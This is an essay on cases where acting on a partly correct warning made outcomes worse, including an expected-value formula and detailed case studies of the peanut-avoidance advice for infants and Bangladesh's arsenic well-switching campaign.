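# When acting early on a partially correct warning makes outcomes worse

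## What a partially correct warning is, and how acting on it can do harm

A partially correct warning is right that a danger exists but wrong about its cause, its timing, who poses it or what would reduce it. People who act on such a warning can end up worse off than if they had ignored it. Suppose a surveyor tells a village that the hillside above it is unstable and will slide within the year. The villagers decide that the weight of the trees is dragging the slope down, so they fell the trees. But the roots were holding soil that rainwater was loosening, and without them the hillside comes down that winter.

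The villagers' plan rested on four claims: the hillside is dangerous, the trees are the cause, the slide will come within a year, and felling the trees makes it less likely. Any of these could have been true while another was false. The surveyor's evidence, perhaps cracks in the soil and a leaning fence, was relevant to the danger and a little to the timing, but not to the trees. But once the villagers accepted that the hillside was dangerous, they felt they had a reason to fell the trees, and anyone who objected would have seemed to doubt the danger.

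Experts also go from evidence of a danger to confidence in a remedy. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this practice by giving 755 patients either encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Doctors had good evidence that the extra beats were dangerous, but much weaker evidence that suppressing them with these drugs would save lives.

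*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a disagreement among philosophers about what the case shows. Howick sets out the standard reading, that statistics from trials should outrank reasoning from mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case cannot settle which kind of evidence deserves more trust.

London's response to cholera was based on a mistaken idea of its cause. For much of the nineteenth century most doctors blamed disease on miasma, the foul air given off by rotting matter, so the urgent task was to get waste out of houses. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) traces where that waste went. Before 1815 London did not allow household drains to connect to its sewers, and residents stored their sewage in cesspits. After the ban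 ended, flush toilets sent sewage through the sewers into the Thames, where water companies drew drinking water. Edwin Chadwick, the most influential health reformer of the century, thought the harm from polluting rivers was "almost inappreciable" compared with the illness caused by leaving filth in crowded districts.

Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water. The 1849 epidemic killed at least 14,000 Londoners, and Picard (2005) writes in *Victorian London* that Chadwick had unwittingly helped it spread by urging that drains be flushed into the Thames. It is hard to say how much he contributed, because growing amounts of sewage had been entering the river since 1815, and the cesspits it came from had been seeping into shallow wells. Davenport and colleagues suggest only that towns that modernised early could have fouled their own water, and that towns that kept their cesspits and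 scattered wells may have had a lower risk of a major outbreak.

A warning that gets the cause wrong can still lead to a remedy that works. Belief in miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease, had led reformers to pollute London's water. Many legislators still believed in it in the summer of 1858, when the Thames smelled so bad that they finally let the engineer Joseph Bazalgette build sewers to carry the waste out past the city. The sewers helped anyway. Halliday (2001) points out in *Death and miasma in Victorian London* that the city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck an area that the sewers did not yet protect.

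### Sign errors and their neighbours

A sign error is a remedy that people expect to reduce harm but that increases it, compared with not acting or with waiting. When many people use a remedy, the comparison is between average levels of harm. Seat belts are not a sign error, even though a belt can trap a driver in a burning car, because they save far more drivers than they trap.

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist or did not arrive. If the hillside had been solid rock, the villagers would have lost their trees for nothing, but nobody would have been buried. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner count a case of government regulation as a false alarm only if regulators suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Saccharin, a sweetener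 that American regulators treated as a possible cause of cancer, meets this test. Hansen and Tickner keep a separate category for "risk-risk trade-offs", where regulators acted against one risk and had to reckon with a countervailing risk, a different danger that the remedy creates or increases. Some sign errors belong in that category, but others, like felling the trees, make the original danger worse.

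Wasted effort leaves the harm unchanged. If the villagers had put up a fence at the foot of the slope and the mud had gone straight through it, they would have lost only what the fence cost. But if the district council had been about to send engineers to drain the hillside, and called them off because the village seemed to be handling the problem, the fence would have made things worse. Recognizing that damage requires knowing what the council would have done without the fence.

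The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel illustrate it with a street accident in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a 2018 guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A first-year medical student gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student has visibly helped, but the patient is worse off than if the student had stayed away. 80,000 Hours admits to a mild case of its own. Its announcement that it would research how to do good with a career delayed others in its community from starting similar projects.

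Any historical claim of a sign error therefore depends on what would have happened without the action. The hillside might have collapsed even with its trees still standing. In the heart trial, the placebo group showed what happened without the treatment, which is why the result convinced people so quickly. London's removal of its cesspits has no such comparison group. In cases like that, historians have to argue from similar places or from what the people involved were planning, and careful historians may never agree.

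The same case can be both a sign error and a good bet that lost. A committee may follow the best evidence of its day and still recommend something that hurts people. Each case therefore needs two judgments. Whether the remedy was a sign error depends on what it did, and whether the decision was a good bet depends on what people could have known when they made it.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication, with 692 people, of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. Some participants read that the physician went ahead and the operation succeeded, others that it failed.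 On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they rated the physician's decision at 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although both versions gave the same odds. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower when the patient did badly. Anyone who looks back at a failed remedy is open to the same bias, and will tend to conclude that the people responsible should have known it would fail.

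### Why being surer of the danger does not settle the matter

A small formula separates confidence in the danger from confidence in the remedy. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If it is real, the remedy works as intended with probability q and averts harm b; otherwise it adds harm h. Assume for now that the remedy does nothing if the danger is absent. The expected gain from acting is then

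p[qb − (1 − q)h]

If b = 100 and h = 300, in the same unit, the bracket equals 400q − 300, which is positive only if q exceeds 0.75. This threshold does not depend on p, because p multiplies the whole bracket.

| Chance that the remedy works (q) | Expected gain if p = 0.2 | Expected gain if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −12 | −54 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +12 | +54 |

Suppose someone gives the remedy a 60% chance of working, and at those odds acting has an expected loss. If new evidence raises their confidence in the danger from 20% to 90%, that expected loss more than quadruples, because being surer of the danger makes the loss larger and doesn't turn it into a gain. Yet the case for acting will feel much stronger to them.

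In general, the remedy helps on average when q is greater than h/(b + h). Many remedies can also have no effect, which makes the test easier to pass. The chance of helping then only has to be more than h/b times the chance of harming. If the harm is three times the benefit, helping has to be more than three times as likely as harming, so a remedy with a 30% chance of helping and a 5% chance of harming is still worth trying.

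Learning that a danger is more severe is different from learning that it is more probable, because greater severity can raise b without changing h. If b were 900 and h still 300, a remedy with more than a one-in-four chance of working would be worth it, so people who argue for desperate measures against enormous dangers may have a point. Their argument is weaker when the remedy can cause the danger itself, since h then grows along with b.

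The formula also treats p and q as separate, but sometimes one piece of evidence changes both. The physician John Snow's evidence that cholera travelled in water identified the cause, so Londoners could learn something from it about both the danger and what to do. Evidence about causes helps someone choosing a remedy more than further proof that people are dying does.

The result fails when a remedy does harm even if the danger is absent. In 1976 the United States vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and Hansen and Tickner record that the response caused some deaths. If c is the harm done when the danger is absent, the expected gain becomes p[qb − (1 − q)h] − (1 − p)c, so whether to act now depends on p, the probability of the danger. With q at 0.9, the bracket equals 60, and if c is 20, the expected gain is positive only when p exceeds 0.25.

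Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If B is 60 and H is 20, the threshold is again 0.25. The rule fits ordinary practice at the extremes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. The rule assumes that the treatment does more good than harm to people who have the disease; if it does more harm than good, treatment is not justified at any probability.

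Earlier writers mostly asked why people misjudge these quantities. In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed ignorance and error among the causes. Another cause he listed is that people can want the intended result so urgently that they never consider any others. An alarming warning can easily create that urgency.

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often hold that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for believing this also support believing that some interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones. If they are right, h will sometimes be much larger than b. If h were a hundred times b, the remedy would need a better than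 99% chance of working.

Taken too far, this becomes an excuse for never doing anything, since a determined critic can imagine a disastrous h for any proposal. Wiblin and Lempel worry about that, and expect cautious people, who least need the advice, to follow it most closely. They answer that the risk is uneven. They consider global health fairly safe, because the field is large and can often measure its successes. They expect accidental harm to concentrate in "fragile fields", which are new, get poor feedback, or lack an expert consensus, and they suggest that policy on transformative AI may be the riskiest area they recommend. These are experienced judgements based on examples, without a count of successes and failures.

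### The eight cases

Each of the eight cases below has a warning that was at least partly right, an action that people took because of it, and a serious argument that the action made things worse. Four come from public health and war: the advice to keep peanuts from infants, the closing of arsenic-contaminated wells in Bangladesh, arms races against rivals who were not racing, and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The other four concern AI: companies founded for the sake of safety, safety research that improved commercial products, research agendas built for a kind of AI that did not arrive, and laws written while the technology was still changing. The cases were chosen because someone had argued that the action backfired, so they can't be used to estimate how often such actions backfire. That estimate would require a set of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

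The evidence is best for the peanuts and the wells, where researchers measured outcomes. A randomised trial compared infants who ate peanut with infants who avoided it, and economists compared child deaths in Bangladeshi households that had reason to abandon their wells with deaths in similar households that had no such reason. The evidence on the arms races and the reactor comes from archives and interviews, which contain a good deal about what the rival was doing at the time but much less about what it would have done if left alone. The AI cases are recent, many of the important documents are private, and people who took part in the decisions still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

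## The advice to keep peanuts from infants

Peanut allergy can kill within hours, few children outgrow it, and in the 1990s British and American doctors were seeing more of it. The British government asked a group of scientists, the Committee on Toxicity, whether children who encountered peanuts early in life were more likely to become allergic. *Peanut Allergy* (1998), the committee's report, cites an investigation that found six deaths and seven near-deaths from food allergy among children and adolescents in 14 months. Four of the thirteen were allergic to peanuts. The committee knew that the people at risk were roughly those who had atopy, an inherited tendency to eczema, asthma and hay fever, or whose close relatives did.

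The committee advised that children with an atopic parent or sibling should eat no peanuts until they were at least three. It added that atopic mothers, and mothers with atopy elsewhere in the family, "may wish to avoid" peanuts while pregnant or breastfeeding. Two years later, the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice about high-risk infants in *Hypoallergenic infant formulas* (2000), a statement mainly about formula milk. According to the medical publisher Skyscape, it recommended waiting until age one for cow's milk, two for eggs, and three for peanuts, tree nuts and fish. The academy based its advice about peanut allergy partly on eczema studies, in which infants had less eczema if they drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late.

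The British committee had similar evidence. In one trial of 120 high-risk children, 40% of the comparison group had an allergic disorder by about their first birthday, against 13% of the children on a restricted diet. But that diet excluded dairy, eggs, fish and nuts, and the families had also treated their carpets and covered their mattresses against dust mites. In another trial, closer to what the committee was about to recommend, parents withheld peanuts until age three and also restricted other foods. Those children had less food allergy than the others at age two, but there was no difference by age seven.

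The committee called its advice precautionary, listed the gaps in the science, and proposed a study to find out whether the advice changed the number of children with peanut allergy. It also noted that peanut allergy seemed to be rare in Africa and Asia, and suggested genetic differences or "the development of tolerance" as possible reasons. Several pages away, it named damaged skin as a possible route to allergy. The later explanation combined these two ideas, tolerance and damaged skin.

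The advice reached many families that the committee had not meant it for. Hourihane, Aiken and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of government advice to pregnant mothers regarding peanut avoidance*, studied mothers of the first British schoolchildren conceived after 1998. They found that 61% remembered the advice, and that mothers with atopy were no more likely to remember it than the others. Fewer acted on it, and only 3.8% stopped eating peanuts while pregnant.

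### How avoidance could cause the allergy

A food allergy develops in two stages. In the first, called sensitisation, the immune system responds to a protein in the food by making IgE antibodies, which attach to mast cells in the skin, gut and airways. When a sensitised child encounters the protein again, the protein binds to those antibodies and the mast cells release histamine and other chemicals, which cause a rash, swelling and sometimes collapse. Many children react the first time they knowingly eat peanut, so something must have sensitised them before that meal.

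Du Toit, Katz and colleagues (2008), in *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence*, set out an explanation in which the effect of peanut protein depends on how a baby is exposed to it. People who eat peanuts carry the protein on their hands and in their saliva, and a baby in the same house touches it. If the baby has eczema, the protein can enter through the damaged skin and cause sensitisation. When a baby eats peanut, the protein enters through the gut, which usually leads to tolerance, meaning that the immune system stops reacting to it. Parents who keep peanut out of a baby's diet therefore remove the protective exposure, while exposure through the skin continues as long as anyone else at home eats peanuts.

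Each half of this account had some support by 2008. Infants with eczema whose parents had used skin creams containing peanut oil had a much higher risk of peanut allergy (odds ratio 6.8). In mice, a single dose of an allergen by mouth could prevent later sensitisation. In humans, wearing nickel braces before ear piercing similarly seemed to protect teenagers from nickel allergy, and people who inhaled or touched pancreatic extract became allergic to it while people who swallowed it did not. Researchers had published early versions of both observations by 1996.

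### Britain, Israel and the LEAP trial

Du Toit and colleagues tested the idea in people by comparing Jewish schoolchildren in London and the Tel Aviv area, who had similar ancestry but different diets as babies. By nine months, 69% of Israeli infants were eating peanut, compared with 10% of British infants. In questionnaires covering about 8,600 schoolchildren, the rate of peanut allergy was 1.85% in Britain and 0.17% in Israel. British children also had far more eczema, but their risk of peanut allergy was still 5.8 times as high after the researchers adjusted for eczema, age and other allergies.

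Tree nut allergy was also much more common in Britain than in Israel, even though infants in the two countries started eating tree nuts at about the same age. The researchers suggested that tolerance to peanut might extend to similar proteins in other nuts. British and Israeli children might also have differed in some way that nobody had measured, and only a randomised trial could rule that out.

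The group had already begun a randomized trial, Learning Early about Peanut Allergy (LEAP). Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) reported its results in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. Between December 2006 and May 2009, they enrolled 640 infants in Britain, aged four to eleven months, who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Each had a skin-prick test, in which a nurse or doctor pricks a little peanut extract into the skin and measures the resulting bump, or wheal. The researchers excluded another 76 infants with large wheals, who were probably already allergic.

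They then assigned infants at random to eat peanut or to avoid it until the age of five. Infants in the eating group first took a test dose. Seven reacted and had to avoid peanut, but the researchers still counted them in the eating group. The others ate at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week over three or more meals, preferably as Bamba, a puffed peanut snack that Israeli babies eat. At five, nearly all the children in both groups ate peanut as a test.

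| Skin test at the start | Children assessed | Allergic at five, avoiding group | Allergic at five, eating group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheal | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Wheal of 1–4 mm | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% |

*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* (2015) calculates that eating peanut prevented one case of allergy for about every seven infants who ate it. Parents knew which group their child was in, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference in allergy rates, because the researchers tested for allergy directly and used a blinded test for any child who seemed likely to react. Few children dropped out, and even if all the missing children in the eating group had been allergic and none of those in the avoiding group had, the eating group would still have had a lower rate of allergy.

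The trial tested only the effect of eating peanut, because it did not randomise what touched the infants' skin. When the children were five, the researchers collected dust from many of their beds. They found some peanut in the avoiding group's beds and about 22 times as much in the eating group's. Yet the eating group had far less allergy, so eating peanut seems to protect children even when there is a lot of it in their homes. The claim that peanut protein sensitises infants through broken skin still depends mostly on observational studies.

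In an extension called LEAP-On, the researchers asked all the children to give up peanut for a year. Those who had eaten it as infants remained protected, according to the Benaroya Research Institute's *Protection against peanut allergy by early consumption persists*. WIC Resources' parent guide *How Starting Solid Foods at the Right Time* reports that the benefit continued into the teenage years.

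For infants like those in LEAP, avoiding peanut raised the risk of peanut allergy instead of lowering it, and the evidence for this is about as good as medicine produces. But the official advice covered a different and larger group, because an infant could count as high-risk for having one allergic parent or sibling, even without eczema or an egg allergy. Most of these infants were probably less likely to develop peanut allergy than those in LEAP, so avoidance would have harmed a smaller share of them.

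### Allergy rates after the reversal

After LEAP, American experts reversed the advice, first with interim guidance in 2015 and then with full guidelines in 2017. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, 2025) looked for an effect in the medical records of about 125,000 American children up to the age of three. Before the change, 0.79% had a diagnosis of peanut allergy. That fell to 0.53% among children who entered the records after the interim guidance, and to 0.45% among those who entered around or after the release of the full guidelines.

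The researchers had no record of what parents fed their babies, so they could not show that the guidelines caused the fall. They identified allergies from diagnostic codes and prescriptions for adrenaline injectors, which depend on how doctors diagnose as well as on how many children are allergic. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) quotes the allergist Hugh Sampson, who supports early feeding but thinks better diagnosis may account for some of the change. The figures for other foods give this view some support. Milk allergy also fell, from 0.38% to 0.21%, although the 2017 guidelines were about peanut.

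A rough calculation also suggests that feeding was not the whole explanation. *Early Introduction of Food Allergens and Risk of Developing Food Allergy* covers 770 American infants who were in hospital with a lung infection between 2011 and 2014, and reports that 27% had eaten peanut by their first birthday. In a 2022 national survey, about 59% had. If eating peanut by age one cuts any child's risk by 80%, as it did in LEAP, that increase would reduce peanut allergy by about a third, but the recorded fall was 43%. Even a third may be too high, because the fall was recorded in children born several years before the survey, and many infants who had tried peanut were probably not eating it three times a week.

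Australia provides a better test, because researchers there used the same methods on two samples of one-year-olds about ten years apart. *Association Between Earlier Introduction of Peanut and Prevalence of Peanut Allergy* (Soriano et al., 2022) compared infants from before and after a 2016 guideline that recommended early peanut for all infants. After the guideline, three times as many infants were eating peanut by age one. InSight+'s *Early peanut exposure embraced by Aussie parents* reports that, after adjustment for ancestry and other factors, peanut allergy fell from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

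This is consistent with LEAP, but it suggests that the benefit across a whole country is smaller than the trial's 81% reduction would lead people to expect. Some infants become allergic before anyone can feed them peanut. LEAP excluded infants who probably had the allergy already, while a population survey includes them. Most children are also at much lower risk than those in LEAP, so they have less to gain.

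### How much of the rise the advice caused

In their 2008 paper, Du Toit and colleagues wrote that avoidance advice "could explain the continued increase" in peanut allergy, but the advice cannot explain how the increase began. On the Isle of Wight, where researchers followed several groups of children from birth, peanut allergy and sensitisation were roughly three times as common in children born in 1994–6 as in those born in 1989–90, before the committee had given any advice. Sensitisation had not risen any further among children born in 2001–2, after the advice.

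The comparison with Israel supports the same conclusion. The British pupils aged 12 to 18 in that survey were all past weaning by 1998, so the advice came too late to affect them. Yet 1.03% of them reported a peanut allergy, about five times the 0.19% among Israelis the same age.

Few British parents gave their babies peanut even before the official advice to avoid it. The Committee on Toxicity reprinted a 1986 survey in which only about 3% of infants aged six to twelve months ate any peanut product. LEAP compared avoidance with eating peanut several times a week, but without the advice most British families would probably have avoided peanut out of habit. The advice could plausibly have done harm by stopping families who would otherwise have fed their babies peanut, and perhaps also by making the habit harder to change, but nobody has measured how many children became allergic as a result.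 Hourihane and colleagues, who found peanut allergy in 1.8% of the children conceived just after the advice, concluded that they could not tell whether it had helped, harmed or made no difference.

### The years without advice, and the trial nobody ran

The American academy withdrew its recommendation in 2008. According to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*, the academy found no convincing evidence for delaying peanut but gave no further guidance on when to start it. Britain revised its own advice in 2009. Australia had also dropped its advice to delay in 2008, but InSight+'s *Impact of peanut allergy in Australia* reports that most parents there continued to avoid peanut in the first year. The large change in feeding came only after 2016, when official guidance told parents to give peanut in the first year.

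The advice to avoid peanuts was held to a lower standard of evidence than a change to that advice. The committees had recommended avoidance without a trial showing that it prevented peanut allergy. By 2008 Du Toit and colleagues suspected that the advice was causing the allergy, yet they wrote that it should "remain unchanged" until a trial had settled the question. Their position was defensible, because they had only a comparison between two countries, and feeding peanut to infants who are already allergic can be dangerous.

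Researchers in 2000 had the means to run LEAP, which required skin-prick tests, peanut snacks, supervised test meals and five years of follow-up. But they lacked the Israeli comparison that made the idea persuasive, and an ethics committee might well have refused to let them feed peanut to high-risk babies while official bodies were warning against it. Health officials could have avoided that problem by giving the advice to a random half of high-risk families before issuing it nationally, and leaving the rest to feed their children as they liked. Because so few British babies ate peanut, such a trial would have needed a great many families and might have found nothing.

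The committees' advice looked safe because avoiding peanuts seemed harmless to a child. In the earlier formula, they were treating h, the harm a remedy adds when it goes wrong, as roughly zero, so even a slim chance of benefit was enough to justify the advice. The British committee's remark about tolerance was a reason to doubt that assumption, though a weak one at the time. LEAP took just over eight years from first enrolment to results. The same trial, begun in 2000, would have reported in 2008, when the American academy withdrew its advice and had nothing to replace it with.

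## Closing arsenic-contaminated wells in Bangladesh

Health officials in Bangladesh urged families to give up wells containing arsenic. Unlike the committees that advised against peanuts, they had a strong reason to worry about their advice, because earlier officials had promoted those wells to stop children dying of diarrhoea.

Bangladesh is crowded and often floods, so human waste easily reaches its ponds and rivers. In the 1970s about 140 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, and diarrhoea killed as many as 36 of them, according to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011). The government, UNICEF, the World Bank and others paid for tubewells, narrow pipes with a hand pump that bring up groundwater, which carries far fewer germs. They installed an estimated 8.6 million shallow tubewells between the 1970s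 and the 1990s. By the end of that period, at least 94% of rural Bangladeshis had switched from surface water to groundwater, according to *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019).

Arsenic occurs naturally in Bangladesh's groundwater and has no taste or smell. Doctors first documented arsenic poisoning there in 1994. Four years later the British Geological Survey tested wells across the country, and its results implied that about 20 million people were drinking water with more arsenic than the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre. Krupoff, Mobarak and van Geen (2020) quote the World Health Organization's description of the contamination across South Asia as "the largest mass poisoning in human history".

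In 1999 the government and its foreign donors began testing about five million wells for arsenic. Testers painted 1.4 million red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe, and the campaign urged families to stop drinking from the red ones. About 20% of the country's population switched to another source. Buchmann and colleagues count the campaign among the most successful in recent history at changing behavior, but they think it caused deaths.

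The nearest safe water was often some distance away. A deep tubewell, which reaches water with little arsenic, cost about $800, four times as much as a shallow one, and few households could afford it. One large programme built just over 9,000 of them in 1,800 villages between 1998 and 2006. Many villages had little access to deep groundwater, and some officials wrongly feared that the deep water contained arsenic too. Partly for that reason, the government's 2004 arsenic policy stated a preference for surface water, which the wells had replaced.

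### How switching wells could spread diarrhoea

A family without a pump in the yard can't draw water whenever someone is thirsty. They have to carry it home and store it, and people then dip dirty hands and cups into the container. In Araihazar, a district where researchers have studied arsenic for decades, families who gave up a shallow well for a safe one spent fifteen times as long fetching water. They may also have used less water, which is dangerous for a child with diarrhoea, who can die of dehydration within days. Ponds were closer, but their water was full of germs, and most rural households had stopped filtering or treating water once they had tubewells.

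Many families switched to a neighbour's shallow well instead, but Wu and colleagues found that children were more likely to have diarrhoea if their shallow well was low in arsenic. Fine sediment often lies above shallow groundwater that is high in arsenic, and it probably keeps out sewage seeping down from the surface. Shallow groundwater that is low in arsenic tends to lack this protection. The researchers used about 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea that health workers recorded in the Matlab area between 2000 and 2006. Compared with children whose shallow wells exceeded the national arsenic limit, those whose wells had 10 to 50 micrograms per litre were 11% more likely to have diarrhoea, and those whose wells had 10 micrograms or less were 26% more likely. These figures are rough because the researchers had to guess which well many families used, and only about one shallow well in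 eighteen was within the limit.

The campaign may also have protected some infants. Researchers writing for the development website Ideas for India estimate that it led mothers in moderately contaminated areas to breastfeed for 0.6 months longer. Breastfed babies drink less water from storage jars, so the campaign may have harmed babies less than dirty water alone would have.

### Child deaths in Barisal

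Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that one household's well can be badly contaminated while a neighbour's is safe. Buchmann and colleagues used this variation to compare families who had a reason to switch water sources with families in the same village who did not. In 2007 they surveyed households in 162 villages of Barisal, one of the most contaminated districts, and in 2009 they returned to test each household's nearest shallow well and its stored drinking water. They counted wells with more than 60 micrograms of arsenic per litre as contaminated. Over 65% of households had used contaminated wells before 2000, but by 2009 only 1% were still drinking contaminated water.

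The researchers then measured how the gap in child deaths between the two groups changed after 2000, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, as long as nothing else changed for only one of them. Comparing within villages mattered because contaminated and uncontaminated villages differed in wealth. Within a village, the two groups looked similar on almost all of the 20 characteristics the researchers checked.

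The main results cover about 12,000 children. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Death before age | Rate in the comparison group | Increase from having a contaminated well after 2000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.9% | 1.9 percentage points | −0.5 to 4.3 |
| Two | 4.6% | 2.9 percentage points | 0.2 to 5.6 |
| Five | 11.1% | 5.2 percentage points | 1.4 to 8.9 |

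The figure people usually quote from this study is a 46% increase in deaths before age five, with an interval of about 13% to 80%. Child deaths were falling across the area at the time, so most of the harm came from some families missing out on that improvement. In the simplest version of the analysis, the death rate before age five fell by 5.8 percentage points in households with safe wells and by 1.1 points in households with contaminated ones.

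Two further results support the idea that switching wells caused the difference. Among households that all had reason to switch, those above 100 micrograms fared no worse than those below, though they should have done worse if some hidden factor connected with arsenic were responsible. Child deaths also rose sharply among families who gave up a contaminated well and had no deep well within 400 metres, but did not rise measurably among those with plenty of deep wells that close.

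*The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2022), a revised and retitled version of the study, reports 28% higher child mortality, down from the original 46%, and 47% higher mortality among the elderly. Families with a deep well within 300 metres saw no increase. Using verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives how a person died, the team attributed the sudden rise to diarrhoea. The study is still a working paper, but 28% is the better figure to use for child mortality.

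Even a 28% rise in child deaths is surprisingly large. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths under five in 2000, so deaths from diarrhoea would have had to more than double to produce it. Buchmann and colleagues cite a 2003 estimate by Lokuge and colleagues that abandoning a shallow well would raise a household's risk of diarrhoea by just 20%. If deaths rose in proportion to cases, that would add only about 5% to child deaths. Wu and colleagues also doubt that tubewells caused most of the earlier fall in child mortality, and point in particular to the spread of oral rehydration salts. Deaths could have risen faster than cases if families who fetched water from far away had too little of it to give a sick child. But the evidence that switching wells killed children is stronger than the evidence about how many died as a result.

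### What arsenic does to adults

Arsenic usually takes decades to kill, through cancer and heart disease, and most of its victims are adults, but it may harm younger people too. Rahman, Sohel and colleagues (2013), in *Increased Childhood Mortality and Arsenic in Drinking Water in Matlab, Bangladesh*, followed 58,406 children aged 5 to 18 and linked arsenic to a higher risk of death. But deaths at those ages were rare. The researchers counted 185 from causes other than accidents, about one a year for every 2,000 children.

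If arsenic was killing many adults, giving up contaminated wells should eventually have lengthened their lives. Buchmann and colleagues tested this by comparing the ages at which household heads' parents had died. Before 2000, they found no difference between households with contaminated wells and those with safe ones. Afterwards, the risk of dying in households with contaminated wells rose by 27% relative to the others. They concluded that arsenic had done adults little measurable harm and that giving up the wells had shortened adults' lives too.

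That conclusion is weaker than the one about children. The researchers obtained ages at death for only 53% of households. The period before 2000 starts in 1970, when many of the wells did not yet exist, so arsenic, which kills slowly, would have had little time to cause deaths. For the same reason, some of the extra deaths after 2000 could be the result of drinking from the wells in the 1980s and 1990s. The verbal autopsies in the revised study make that less likely, but relatives may find it easier to recognise diarrhoea than heart disease.

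Studies that followed adults over time have found large effects from arsenic. In Araihazar, Argos and colleagues (2010) attributed about a fifth of all deaths in a group of more than 10,000 adults to arsenic. The death rate was nearly 70% higher among people exposed to over 150 micrograms per litre than among people exposed to less than 10. Buchmann and colleagues object that the villages with clean wells had 42% more assets on average and that the analysis did not account for this. Richer people tend to live longer whatever water they drink, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from arsenic.

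A larger study by Sohel and colleagues did adjust for household assets and education. *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food*, a European food-safety review, gives the study's results for about 116,000 people over the age of 15. Compared with people whose wells had less than 10 micrograms, the risk of death from causes other than accidents was 16% higher at 10 to 49 micrograms, 26% higher at 50 to 149, and about 35% higher above that. The risk of death from infection was also higher, by 59% at the highest level. Arsenic might make infections more deadly, or the adjustment might have missed some of the effects of poverty.

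The best evidence for the campaign came in 2025, from two decades of data on the Araihazar adults. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) describes how researchers tracked each person's exposure by repeatedly measuring arsenic in their urine. People whose levels went from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels stayed high, and about as likely as people whose levels were low throughout. Columbia Climate School's *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death* (2025) reports that the pattern held after adjustment for age, smoking and socioeconomic status. Nobody assigned people to lower their exposure, so those who did may have been more careful about their health in other ways, but village wealth alone can no longer easily explain the link between arsenic and death.

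The two bodies of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Araihazar results concern chronic disease in adults, so they could be right even if switching wells killed many small children. The two do disagree about adults, but the Araihazar evidence is stronger there because researchers measured each person's exposure and recorded deaths as they happened. The setting may also have mattered, since Araihazar had many safe wells close to unsafe ones and gained deep community wells during the study.

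The campaign probably did more harm than good for young children whose families had no deep well nearby. Its net effect on Bangladesh as a whole is still unclear. Most of the extra child deaths came soon after people switched water sources, while the campaign could go on preventing adult deaths for decades, and nobody has convincingly compared the two totals. The result also depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life lost, since a child who dies of diarrhoea loses many more years than an adult who dies of cancer at sixty.

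### Building deep wells first

By 2003 officials had enough information to see that abandoning shallow wells might do about as much harm as good. Lokuge and colleagues, counting only the effects of arsenic with strong causal evidence, had attributed 0.3% of the country's disease burden to it, against 7.2% to 12.1% for diarrhoea. If a fifth of the population gave up shallow wells and their diarrhoea rose by 20%, as the same researchers expected, the national burden of diarrhoea would rise by 4%, which is 0.3% to 0.5% of all disease. On those figures, switching wells would cause at least about as much disease as it prevented, even if it ended arsenic disease completely. Later studies of adults suggest that 0.3% was much too low, which strengthens the case for the campaign considerably. But in 2003 nobody had measured how switching affected child deaths, and public messages still presented leaving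 a red well as safe.

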